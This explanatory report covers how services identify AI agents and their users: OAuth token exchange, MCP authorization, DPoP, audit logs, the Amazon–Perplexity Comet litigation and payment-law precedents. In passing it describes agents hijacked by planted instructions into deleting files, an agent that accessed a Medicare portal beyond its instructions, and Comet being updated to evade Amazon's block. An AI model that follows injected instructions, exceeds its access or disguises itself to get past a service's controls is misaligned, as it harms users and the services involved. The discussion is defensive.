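 "file": "reports/q3.xlsx", "sub": "dana",
 "client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
 "scope": "files:read files:delete", "token_id": "7f3a"}
```

The client ID in a delegated token's audit entry identifies the client that obtained the token. If a browsing agent used that token to delete a file, the entry would point to the wrong program. A shared key's entry looks much less informative, but it would leave open which program deleted the file instead of misidentifying it.

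Finally, suppose Dana's assistant calls the document server, which deletes the file using a delegated token:

```json
{"time": "2026-10-05T02:14:07Z", "operation": "delete",
 "file": "reports/q3.xlsx", "sub": "dana",
 "act": {"sub": "https://docs.example",
         "act": {"sub": "https://assistant.example"}},
 "scope": "files:delete", "token_id": "c81e"}
```

The entry names Dana, the document server that sent the request, and the assistant that had called the document server.

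| Question | Shared service key | Copied user token | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which user? | No answer | Dana | Dana |
| Which client? | No answer | The one that obtained the token, perhaps wrongly | The assistant, through the document server |
| Which agent run? | No answer | No answer | No answer, unless each run has its own token |
| Under what permission? | Whatever the key allows | `files:read` and `files:delete` | `files:delete` |

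None of the entries identifies the agent run by default. MCP's July 2026 version also removed the session header, according to Descope's list of changes, so a tool server can't use it to group the calls from one conversation. One remedy is for the host to get a new token for each run. The token's ID then distinguishes that run from others, and the authorization server can look up when it issued the token and who approved it.

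### How a token comes to name several parties

The delegated token in the example comes from a procedure called *token exchange*. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, describe how a service can trade a token it has received for one that works somewhere else. In simplified form, the document server would send this request to the storage company's authorization server:

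```
grant_type    = token exchange
subject_token = Dana's token, received from the assistant
actor_token   = the document server's own token
resource      = https://storage.example
scope         = files:delete
```

The authorization server checks both tokens, applies its policy and issues a new token for the storage company. MCP forbids the document server from forwarding Dana's original token, and with the new token it doesn't have to. But the authorization server has to trust whoever issued the original token, which is easy to arrange within one company and harder between two.

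The new token can represent either impersonation or delegation. In *impersonation*, it names only Dana, and the storage company can't distinguish the document server from her. In *delegation*, the token also has an `act` (for "actor") claim, which identifies the document server as acting for her. Delegation is possible only if the request includes the actor's token as well as the user's. Even then, the authorization server decides whether to record the actor, so a company that wants the actor in the logs should inspect the tokens it gets.

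If the storage company passes the job to another service, that service can exchange the token again. The outermost `act` claim identifies the current actor, and the `act` claims nested inside it identify earlier actors, with the first actor deepest.

Jones and colleagues require services to base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The storage company therefore shouldn't refuse a deletion because an untrusted browsing agent was an earlier actor, even though its log will show that agent. The authorization server is a better place to stop the agent, because a token can contain a `may_act` claim listing who may act for the user, and the server can check this before it issues a delegated token.

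A client can also request one token for several scopes at several services. The token then covers every scope at every service, so three scopes at four services make 12 permissions. The standard lets the server issue a narrower token at each exchange but doesn't require it to. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue that permissions must narrow with every delegation, because otherwise a sub-agent could accumulate powers the user never granted.

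Otsuka and colleagues also conclude that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but lacks a way to chain several. That is a little too harsh, since the nested `act` claim exists for this purpose, but checking the chain is a weakness. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that RFC 8693 lacks common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain across several exchanges. One authorization server might drop an earlier actor, and an investigator reading the last log could not tell that anyone was missing. Their draft defines six ways to record a chain, some of which disclose only part of it.

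Specifications also differ on what the fields mean. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. In that profile, `client_id` identifies a registration, `sub` identifies the party who gave the authority, and `act.sub` identifies the party using it. The distinction matters because one registration can cover thousands of running copies. An IETF (2026) draft proposes that a trusted issuer vouch for each copy, which could then appear as the actor. These drafts are still proposals, so a company that builds its logs around any of them may have to change the format later.

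### One login for all of a company's tool servers

Token exchange needs an authorization server that trusts the issuer of the user's token. Most large companies already have a suitable issuer, the *identity provider* that logs employees in to their work applications. In June 2026, Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced that an MCP extension based on this idea was stable. Model Context Protocol's documentation page of the same name describes the procedure:

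1. Dana logs in to her assistant through the company's identity provider, and the assistant keeps the identity token it receives.
2. The assistant asks the identity provider to exchange that token for a grant addressed to the document server's authorization server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, for example whether Dana's group may use the document server.
4. If the policy allows it, the identity provider signs the grant.
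5. The document server's authorization server checks the grant and issues an access token to the assistant.

Dana doesn't see an approval page for the document server. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) defines the format of the grant, which must name both the user and the client and may also name a separate actor. The grant can also contain the structured authorization details discussed earlier, so a company could in principle limit Dana's assistant to one folder.

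Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and Claude and VS Code were among the first clients. According to Model Context Protocol, the servers that support it include those from Asana, Figma, Linear and several other companies. But support is uneven. Atlassian described its version as a private beta, and clients never turn the extension on by default, according to Model Context Protocol.

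The single audit trail promised in the announcement covers all connectors, but only for decisions to grant access. Once the assistant has its access token, it calls the document server directly, so the identity provider doesn't log the deletion. The provider's log can show that Dana's assistant had access on 5 October, but the document server still has to record what the assistant did.

The documentation also claims that revoking an employee's access takes effect immediately in every client, which seems too strong. The identity provider can refuse new grants at once, but the procedure includes no message to cancel an access token that the document server's authorization server has already issued. Jones and colleagues warn that token exchange doesn't by itself pass on a revocation. If the assistant got a one-hour token at 9:59 and an administrator removed Dana's access at 10:00, the token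 could work until 10:59 unless the two systems had some other way to communicate. Short-lived tokens reduce this problem, and the example in RFC 8693 uses one that lasts a minute.

Removing the approval pages spares employees decisions that many of them would make badly, judging by Anthropic's experiment. It also connects Dana's assistant to every server her administrator has enabled for her, even those she doesn't need that day. One conversation could then easily have everything needed for a leak like the one Invariant Labs demonstrated, so the company still has to restrict which tools are available together.

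### Agents that run without a user

The cleanup agent runs at two in the morning, when nobody is there to log in. *Support OAuth client credentials flow in authorization* (McAdams, 2025) explains that MCP's original authorization rules mentioned a procedure for such cases but later versions dropped it, and proposes restoring it. The proposal led to another extension, which MCP still listed as a draft in July 2026 and has since moved to its stable specifications.

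Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* lets a client log in as itself, without involving a user. The client either presents an ID and a secret or signs a short statement with a private key, and the authorization server returns an access token. The documentation recommends the key, because an attacker with a leaked secret can log in as the client until someone replaces the secret.

A log entry for the cleanup agent would then contain `"sub": "nightly-cleanup"` and no person's name, which is accurate because nobody asked for that run. But someone set the agent up, and the company needs a separate record of who did. The company should also give each agent its own ID. If the reporting agent also logs in as `nightly-cleanup`, the log won't show which agent acted, just as it didn't with the shared key.

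This method is unsuitable for an agent that works on a user's request, because the log would not identify the user. The documentation recommends the ordinary procedure wherever a person should authorize the access. Ready-made support is also limited. When the extension was still a draft, Zuplo's *Machine-to-machine (M2M) MCP authentication with the client credentials grant* found no client listed as supporting it and noted that ChatGPT and Claude didn't support such logins. Developers could write their own clients with the Python or TypeScript SDK.

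### What revoking a credential stops

Suppose five agents share the service key and the cleanup agent starts deleting the wrong files. If the company revokes the key, it also stops the other four agents, one of which may send customers their invoices. The company can instead install a new key in the other four before revoking the old one, but the cleanup agent can keep deleting files in the meantime. If each agent has its own key, the company can revoke only the cleanup agent's key.

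| What the company revokes | What stops |
|---|---|
| The shared service key | All five agents |
| The token Dana copied | Her assistant and her browsing agent |
| Dana's approval of the assistant | The assistant's work for Dana, once existing tokens expire or someone revokes them |
| The assistant's client ID | The assistant's work for every user, with the same delay |
| Dana's account | Everything that acts for Dana, with the same delay |

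Usage limits have a similar effect. Suppose the storage company accepts 1,000 requests an hour from each key, and four of the agents make 100 requests an hour each. If the fifth gets stuck in a loop and sends 50 a minute, the five agents use up the allowance in about 18 minutes. The storage company then refuses requests from all five for the rest of the hour. If it decides the traffic is abuse and bans the key, all five lose access for longer.

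Separate keys take more work to manage. Five agents that each use four services need 20 keys, and someone has to issue, store and replace them. More keys also mean more chances to leave one in a file, which is how the agent at PocketOS got its token. A company with two harmless agents might reasonably decide to share keys. The case for separate keys is stronger if one agent can delete things or another does work that can't stop.

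### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Even when a client has its own identity, a bearer token doesn't show whether that client or a thief is using it. Customers of Drift, a chat product from the software company Salesloft, could connect it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and customer records. Google's Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export data from numerous Salesforce customers between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025. The attacker then searched the data for more credentials, such as passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud.

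These calls didn't need a language model to choose them, but the credential worked the same way as an MCP client's bearer token. Salesforce had separate tokens for Drift, so its customers weren't dealing with an anonymous shared key. The requests still looked like Drift's because they carried Drift's tokens. A log that recorded only the application would have wrongly identified Drift as the one exporting the data.

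Google published network addresses and software names from the attacker's requests so that customers could search their logs for them. The software names were unverified claims by the sender, much like MCP's `clientInfo`, and they were useful because the attacker could have copied Drift's but didn't. The attacker deleted some records of the exports, but according to Google the logs remained intact.

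Drift's separate identity was more useful for containment. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. They could do this without disconnecting other applications, but customers using Drift legitimately also lost their connection.

### Proof of key possession

A stolen token is less useful if the sender must also prove that they hold a particular private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes the standard for this. The client generates a pair of keys and signs its token request with the private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. The client must then send a newly signed proof with each request, and the server checks that the proof matches the token.

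Someone who steals only the token can't produce the proof. If Salesforce had required DPoP, it would have blocked the direct use of Drift's tokens unless the attacker had also obtained the keys, for example because Drift had stored them beside the tokens. Storage that lets a program sign with a key but not copy it protects keys much better.

DPoP would also let the storage company tell Dana's two clients apart in its log. Her browsing agent couldn't use the token copied from her assistant without the assistant's key, so she would have to log in again through the browsing agent and get a separate token. Similarly, an attacker who took over one tool server would receive its clients' tokens but couldn't use them elsewhere without the clients' keys.

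Fett and colleagues state that DPoP doesn't authenticate the client. It shows that the sender holds the same key as the token's original recipient, but an impostor can generate a key too. DPoP also doesn't help if malicious code runs inside the client, because that code can make the client sign anything. Nor does it help if the model follows planted instructions.

A DPoP proof covers the type of HTTP request, the address, the time, a unique ID and a fingerprint of the token, but not the body of the message. An MCP client normally sends all its tool calls to one address with the same type of request, so a proof made for a call that reads a file also fits one that deletes a file. Someone who captured a token and a fresh proof might be able to attach them to a different call. Encryption in transit makes this capture difficult, and a server can refuse a proof whose ID it has already seen. The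 proof could also include more of the message, but the standard leaves that to extensions.

### When the log is right and the cause is still unknown

Suppose all of this works, so the storage company has a delegated token tied to a key, and its log correctly records that Dana's assistant deleted the report through the document server with the scope `files:delete`. The log entry would be the same whether Dana asked for that deletion, the model mistook the report for one of the old drafts she had asked the assistant to remove, or the assistant read a document containing an instruction to delete the report.

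Surapani and colleagues distinguish a record of who gave authority to whom from a record of where information came from and where it could flow. Tokens contain the first kind. Investigators need the second kind to tell an injected instruction from a request by Dana, and that record mostly exists in the host.

The two records have to be linked, most simply by a run ID that appears in both. But the host's record can contain private conversations and files, so keeping it for years creates a privacy risk. The host's maker may also have a conflict of interest, since the record could show that its product was at fault.

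Even a complete record needs interpretation. An approval in the host's log is weak evidence that Dana understood the request, and the model's own account is no more reliable than the agent's "confession" at PocketOS. The text immediately before the call is better evidence. If it contains an instruction to delete the report and Dana wrote nothing similar, injection is the likely cause, though that wouldn't establish whether Dana, her employer or the assistant's maker should pay for the damage.

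Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They find few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. A delegated token helps mainly with tracing. Dana can't effectively challenge the record if it shows only that her assistant acted for her.

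### IDs for individual agents

Two proposals would give services more information about the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Parties dealing with that instance could use the ID to look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. In the deletion example, the storage company could use the ID to find out which run was responsible and whom to contact.

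*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to OAuth. Its scheme combines a token that identifies the user, another that identifies the agent, and a delegation token that links them and states what the agent may do. This resembles a token exchange in which Dana's token and the assistant's are traded for a new one, but with more information about the agent.

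The strongest argument for such schemes is that a service could respond to one agent instead of a whole product. If one run is stuck in a loop, the storage company could stop that run without interrupting the user's other work. A service could also require more information for a payment than for reading a public file. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified where an AI system can have a large effect, such as by making financial transactions or contacting people.

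Privacy is a serious objection. An ID that stays the same across services would let those services combine their logs and follow what a user's agent does all day. A new ID for each run makes this harder, but not if every token also contains Dana's email address. Jones and colleagues recommend including as little personal information as possible and suggest that the user can sometimes be anonymous or pseudonymous. The storage company could receive a pseudonym that only Dana's employer can link to her. It could still block her agent, but would have to ask her employer who she is.

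IDs are also only as trustworthy as their issuers. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can copy them and run many instances, and that nobody can enforce a unique identity for each instance without a link to hardware. Attackers who run a private copy can skip requesting an ID or make one themselves. Services could refuse agents without an ID from a trusted issuer, but that would shut out newcomers, as an approved list of clients does.

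Running a registry, verifying developers and handling complaints would cost money, which would burden small developers more than large ones. For ordinary logs, most of the benefit seems available without a registry. The host can generate a random ID for each run, the authorization server can put it in a short-lived delegated token, and every service in the chain can record it. Dana's company could then find the conversation behind the deleted report without telling the storage company anything else about that conversation. A bank that accepts payments from strangers' agents has a better reason to want a registry, because it has no employer it can ask about those agents.

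## Law and policy when a service cannot tell its clients apart

A client can avoid registration, client IDs and delegated tokens by logging in as its user through a service's ordinary web page. The service receives the user's credential from what looks like the user's browser. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent that works this way. The dispute is largely about whether such an agent must identify itself, although the courts have so far ruled on narrower questions.

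### A shopping agent in the customer's account

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. The browser and the Assistant run on the customer's computer, and the AI models run on Perplexity's servers, according to a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed in support of Perplexity.

When a customer asks the Assistant to buy a kettle, the browser fetches a page from Amazon, and the Assistant sends a screenshot and the customer's instructions to Perplexity's servers. The servers compute the next step, the Assistant carries it out on the page, and the browser sends the request to Amazon. Once the customer has logged in, the browser attaches a cookie to each request so that Amazon recognizes her. The cookie works much like a bearer token. Amazon gets the same credential whether the customer or the Assistant clicks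 a button.

Browsers send a *user-agent string*, a line of text with the browser's name and version, which Amazon could have used to tell the clients apart. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of presenting Comet as Google Chrome. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Like MCP's `clientInfo`, the string is self-reported, and any program can copy Chrome's. Amazon was therefore asking Perplexity to identify its software honestly, not to prove its identity technically, and hoped a court would enforce that request.

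Amazon and Perplexity had already argued about an earlier product. According to Kaba, in November 2024 Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through a small number of shared Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon complained that customers might have trouble returning what they had bought, and Perplexity agreed to stop. Amazon could link those orders to Perplexity but not to its customers' own accounts. Comet avoids this problem by using each customer's own account, but Amazon then can't see which client is using the account.

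Kaba writes that Amazon detected Comet's agent in August 2025, asked Perplexity to identify it, and blocked it when Perplexity refused. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

### What each side wants from identification

Amazon's best argument is that it needs to know when an agent is shopping so that it can monitor agents and restrict those that put customers at risk. Kaba cites security researchers' reports that planted instructions could hijack Comet. Identification wouldn't stop the hijacking, but if a new flaw let any web page take control of Comet, Amazon could suspend purchases from Comet without affecting customers who use other browsers. Without identification, it would have to add checks for everyone or wait for complaints.

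Amazon also objects that Perplexity's terms give it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details. The Electronic Frontier Foundation replies that passwords stay on the customer's device and never reach Perplexity's servers. Both statements could be true, because a company's terms may allow it to collect more data than its product collects.

Other objections are commercial. Kaba complains that the Assistant may miss the best price and doesn't offer to add an item to an existing delivery. These are real drawbacks, but a customer could reasonably accept them to save time.

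Perplexity argues in its opening brief to the appeals court that an agent shopping for a customer does nothing different from a customer using a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). It also questions Amazon's motives, saying in a statement quoted in The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertising.

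The suspicion about Amazon's motives should be taken seriously because Amazon has its own shopping assistants. According to Insurance Journal (2025), these include Rufus, which recommends items and manages carts, and "Buy For Me", which lets customers buy from other brands inside Amazon's app. Amazon had also told Perplexity before Comet's release that its agents would not be welcome, so an honest user-agent string would have led more or less directly to a block. When a large service blocks rival agents that identify themselves, their makers have a good reason to hide them, and customers lose their choice of assistant if the makers are honest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation calls this a "veto power" over how the public uses a website.

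Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits "Buy with Pro" better than Comet, because a delivery app is a business between the restaurant and the diner, while Comet runs on the customer's computer and uses her existing account. But Comet is like a delivery app in that a single company decides how the Assistant behaves for all its users, which Perplexity's argument leaves out. One bad update could therefore affect thousands of accounts at once, unlike a change in one customer's shopping habits.

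Much of the conflict comes from treating identification and admission as one decision. A rule could let Amazon learn which agent is calling and still limit its reasons for refusing it. No such rule applies in this case, so Perplexity could not have identified its agent without giving up its access.

### What the courts have decided

Amazon brought its claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and under a similar California law. The CFAA prohibits intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization.

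| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March 2026 | District Judge Maxine Chesney grants Amazon a preliminary injunction |
| 17 March | The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit puts the injunction on hold |
| 4 August | The Ninth Circuit vacates the injunction |
| 18 August | Amazon asks the full court to rehear the case |
| 10 September | The Ninth Circuit leaves its ruling in place |
| 21 September | News of Amazon's amended complaint |
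| 1 December | Report that the judge has trimmed the amended suit but let some claims proceed |

Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity reached password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. On this view, a customer can't authorize an agent that the service has refused. Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of those accounts and destroy the data it had obtained. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she delayed the order for seven days, and the appeals court put it on hold before it took effect.

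The appeals court decided the case at an earlier step, by asking who "accesses" Amazon's computers. It concluded that the customer does, with the Assistant as her tool. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions to the Assistant doesn't count as entering Amazon's system. The Assistant can't be the one gaining access either, because the law refers to a person. Since the CFAA is also a criminal law, the judges resolved doubts against liability. They worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

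The strongest precedent for Amazon was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same court held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook on its users' behalf after Facebook had blocked it and sent a cease-and-desist letter. Ropes & Gray explain that the judges in that case mainly considered authorization and assumed access without much analysis. The distinction is narrow, because in both cases a user had given permission and the service had clearly refused.

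The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court reasoned that customers who chose the Assistant would blame the Assistant, not Amazon, for a worse shopping experience. It also held that an injunction would have impaired consumer choice and limited a new technology without good reason.

None of this gives agents a right to conceal themselves or to access a service. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as a contract. Contract claims can have serious consequences. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ, which won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn in 2022 and later that year agreed to a judgment with $500,000 in damages for breaching LinkedIn's terms.

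Amazon has since amended its complaint to rely on contract law and to accuse Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had trimmed the suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads. The appeals ruling depended on how Comet exchanges data with Amazon, so a version of Comet built differently might not get the same result.

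The ruling also has an awkward side effect. Wilson Sonsini advise makers of agents to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents use. A maker can follow this advice by running the agent on the user's machine and in the user's logged-in session, which is the arrangement that tells the service least about the client. An agent that connects from its maker's servers is easier to recognize but carries more legal risk if the service objects. (The risk is much smaller with an MCP server whose operator invites outside clients, since there is no refusal to argue over.)

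Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on 20 September without waiting for the courts. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords. Constantin reports that people who had sent Muse shopping saw a notice about an unauthorized AI agent, so Amazon could evidently recognize at least some of Muse's traffic without Meta's cooperation. Perplexity's quick update in 2025 suggests that such detection works only until the agent's maker decides to defeat it.

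### The Medicare portal

Amazon was watching for agents and had a company to complain to. An operator that isn't expecting an agent may have much less information to work with. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that delivers the country's public health insurance payments. The government received a report of the access on 10 September, 84 days later.

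These dates don't establish that the agent saw anyone's health records or that Services Australia failed to notice it. An operator in that position could check its web server logs, which usually record the time, the page requested, the sender's network address and the user-agent string, plus the account if someone has logged in.

| What an agent might do | What the operator's log would show | What would still be missing |
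|---|---|---|
| Load a public page | An ordinary visit | Any sign of an agent, unless the address or string gives it away |
| Try to guess a login | Repeated failures, probably from a few addresses | Who ran the software |
| Use a person's valid login | That person's account | Whether the person or an agent was using it |
| Use a flaw to get past the login | Possibly odd requests, perhaps with no account | The purpose, and who ran the software |

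The table is general and doesn't reconstruct what happened in June. In every row, the operator would need help to connect the request to a particular AI company, because the network address may belong to a cloud provider with thousands of customers and the user-agent string may be Chrome's.

Once the agent's developer provides the times and addresses, the operator can search its logs for them, as Salesforce customers did with the details Google published after the Drift thefts. This only works if the logs still exist. An operator that deletes web logs after 30 days could not check a report that arrived after 84 days. To learn why the agent accessed the service, the operator would have to rely on the developer's own records.

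Quick reporting by AI developers may be more useful to a public agency than better labels on requests, because an agent that has gone beyond its instructions can't be relied on to label them.

### Payment firms that must identify themselves

European payment law offers a precedent for separating identifying a client from deciding whether to admit it. Before the European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), budgeting apps and payment firms often asked customers for their online banking passwords. The firm's software then logged in as the customer and read the pages, a practice known as *screen scraping*. The bank could not easily tell the firm from the customer, and Amazon now complains of the same problem.

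PSD2 has applied since January 2018. It covers firms that start payments from a customer's bank account and firms that collect a customer's account information. Both need authorization or registration from a national regulator. Articles 66 and 67 require a payment firm to identify itself to the bank every time it starts a payment, and an account information firm to do so in every session. The technical rules, in force since September 2019, have firms identify themselves with a digital certificate that contains their authorization number and role. Unlike a user-agent string, the certificate proves which firm is connecting.

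The directive also limits what a firm may do once it has access. An information firm may see only the accounts the customer has designated and the related transactions. A firm that starts payments may not ask for data it doesn't need for that service or use the data for anything else.

In return, the bank has to give these firms access. It can't require a contract first, and it can't treat their requests worse than the customer's own without an objective reason. It may refuse access that it suspects is unauthorized or fraudulent, but it must have evidence and report the refusal to its regulator. A bank with its own budgeting app therefore can't lawfully block a rival's app just because the rival has identified itself.

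Password sharing declined but didn't disappear. Many banks built a separate interface for these firms and send customers to the bank's own page to log in, so the firm never sees their passwords. If the separate interface fails, the rules generally let firms use the web page customers use, but the firms must still identify themselves there. A regulator can exempt a bank from providing this fallback. The directive covers only payment accounts, so it did not address apps that collect passwords for pensions or investments.

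Firms complained that banks' interfaces were unreliable and that banks put obstacles in the customer's way. In a 2020 opinion, the European Banking Authority listed obstacles such as making customers authenticate more often than necessary or type in their account numbers by hand. Firms also lost customers because a rule made people log in again every 90 days, an interval the EU later extended to 180 days. In the European Commission's 2023 review of the directive, banks complained about the cost of building and maintaining interfaces that they couldn't charge for and that firms made little use of.

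These complaints suggest that if lawmakers simply ordered shops to admit identified agents, a shop could still give a rival a slow interface or an extra login page, so someone would have to police quality as well as access. Under PSD2, bank regulators do this. Online shops have no equivalent regulator, and requiring a license for every agent would heavily burden a developer who writes her own. The PSD2 certificate also identifies only the firm, not whether a person, a fixed program or a language model chose the payment.

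Another feature of PSD2 would suit agents and doesn't depend on identifying the client. For most online payments, the customer must confirm with two factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and the confirmation is valid only for a specific amount and recipient. If an agent changed the recipient afterwards, the confirmation would no longer be valid. This is a cruder version of what Sharma and colleagues try to do with PAuth, but it is already used at a very large scale.

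### What the rules on identity and logs require

Few laws outside payments deal with client identification. Several require an organization to identify users or keep logs, but these laws are easily misread as requiring more than they do.

In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule binds health plans, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle electronic health data for them. Its requirement for unique user identification is a single sentence: "Assign a unique name and/or number for identifying and tracking user identity." The rule also requires these organizations to record and examine activity in systems that hold health data, and to verify that people or entities seeking access are who they claim to be. It doesn't list the fields a log must contain.

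Suppose a nurse's AI assistant opens patient records with her login. The hospital appears to meet the identification requirement because the log shows a unique user, although nobody can tell which records she opened herself. Now suppose 30 nurses use an MCP server that reaches the records through one service account. The records system logs them all as one user, so the hospital would need reliable logs at the MCP server to track them individually. The second arrangement is a problem under the existing rule and the first arguably isn't, even though the first would leave an investigator just as uncertain about what the software did.

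The rule defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access". An agent with its own account is arguably such an entity, but the definition is much older than AI agents and doesn't mention software. In January 2025, the US health department proposed requiring a unique identifier for each technology asset as well as each user. That would come closer to client identification, but the proposal isn't binding unless the department finalizes it.

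Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires *high-risk* AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This category includes certain systems for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Under Articles 19 and 26, the system's provider and the organization using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

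These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

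Even then, the logging rules won't help Amazon tell its clients apart. They apply to the AI system, not to the website or tool server it acts on, and they don't require the log to name a client. An ordinary coding or shopping assistant usually isn't high-risk. The Act separately requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, but this doesn't oblige an agent to announce itself to Amazon's server, because a server isn't a person.

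The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses the subject more directly in its catalog of security controls, *Special Publication 800-53*. Under control IA-2, an organization identifies each of its users and associates that identity with processes acting on the user's behalf, a description that fits an employee's agent fairly well. Under control IA-9, it uniquely identifies services and applications before they communicate. Federal agencies have to adopt a baseline set of controls from the catalog, while most other organizations use it voluntarily. Every baseline includes IA-2 but none includes IA-9, so an agency has to identify the employee behind an agent but can decide whether to identify the software.

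In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity center published a concept paper on the identity and authorization of software and AI agents. The center asked for comments on how organizations should identify agents and connect their actions to people, and named MCP and OAuth among the relevant standards. The paper describes a possible project and imposes no duties.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the National Security Agency and its partners, recommends authentication and authorization for any programming interface that an AI system exposes. A tool server like Grafana's without a caller check would fall short of this advice. The document is also guidance, and it came out several months before MCP, so it doesn't discuss how a tool server should distinguish its clients.

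| Rule | Binding on | Identify the user? | Identify the client? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSD2 | Banks and payment firms in the EU | Yes | Yes, the firm |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US health organizations and their contractors | Yes | Not expressly |
| AI Act logging rules | Providers and users of high-risk AI, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only in certain biometric systems | No |
| NIST control IA-2 | US federal agencies | Yes | Only by linking processes to users |
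| NIST control IA-9 | Agencies that select it | No | Yes |

Of these, only PSD2 firmly requires outside software to prove whose it is. A company that wants to know which client made a call will mostly have to ask for identification in its own contracts and technical standards.

### Three policies for unidentified clients

A service that can't identify a client could refuse it, give it fewer rights, or let it in and hold the owner of the credential responsible. Amazon refuses agents when it can detect them, and its agent terms also give it a basis for holding credential owners responsible. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that these terms address customers who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", not companies like Perplexity.

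| Policy | Honest client from an unknown developer | Approved client that planted instructions have hijacked | Client disguised as the user's browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Shut out | Gets in, but the service can suspend it | Gets in |
| Fewer rights | Can do low-risk work | Gets in with its usual rights, but the service can suspend it | Gets the user's full rights |
| Owner responsible | Gets in | Gets in, and the owner bears the loss | Gets in, and the owner bears the loss |

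Refusing unidentified clients works much like keeping an approved list. On an open website, it mostly blocks agents that say what they are, while those that copy Chrome's user-agent string still get in. It also gives the service the power over rivals that Perplexity and its supporters fear. PSD2 shows that lawmakers can limit that power, but only if a regulator enforces the limits.

A gentler policy is to give unidentified clients fewer rights. A document server could let any client with a valid token read files but accept deletions only from clients that have proved their identity. This works well with MCP, where a server can tie scopes to the way a client registered. It works badly on websites built for people, who don't prove which browser they are using. If Amazon let unidentified browsers only view products, its customers couldn't buy anything through the website.

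Such a site can instead limit the action, whoever seems to be taking it. It can ask for confirmation on a phone before any large purchase or change of delivery address, as banks do with payments. This is less convenient for customers, and they may approve without reading, so the site should reserve it for the few actions that matter most. If the confirmation displays the amount and the recipient, the customer can at least check them.

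Holding the credential's owner responsible needs no new technology and leaves her free to choose any agent. It also gives her a reason to use a narrow token. But she may be unable to prevent the loss, because she didn't write the agent and can't inspect it for flaws, and the service may not offer a narrow token, as Crane found when he needed one limited to domains. She may also be unable to recover the money from the agent's maker. Bristows' *Agentic AI* warns that customers may have very little recourse against AI suppliers under their contracts.

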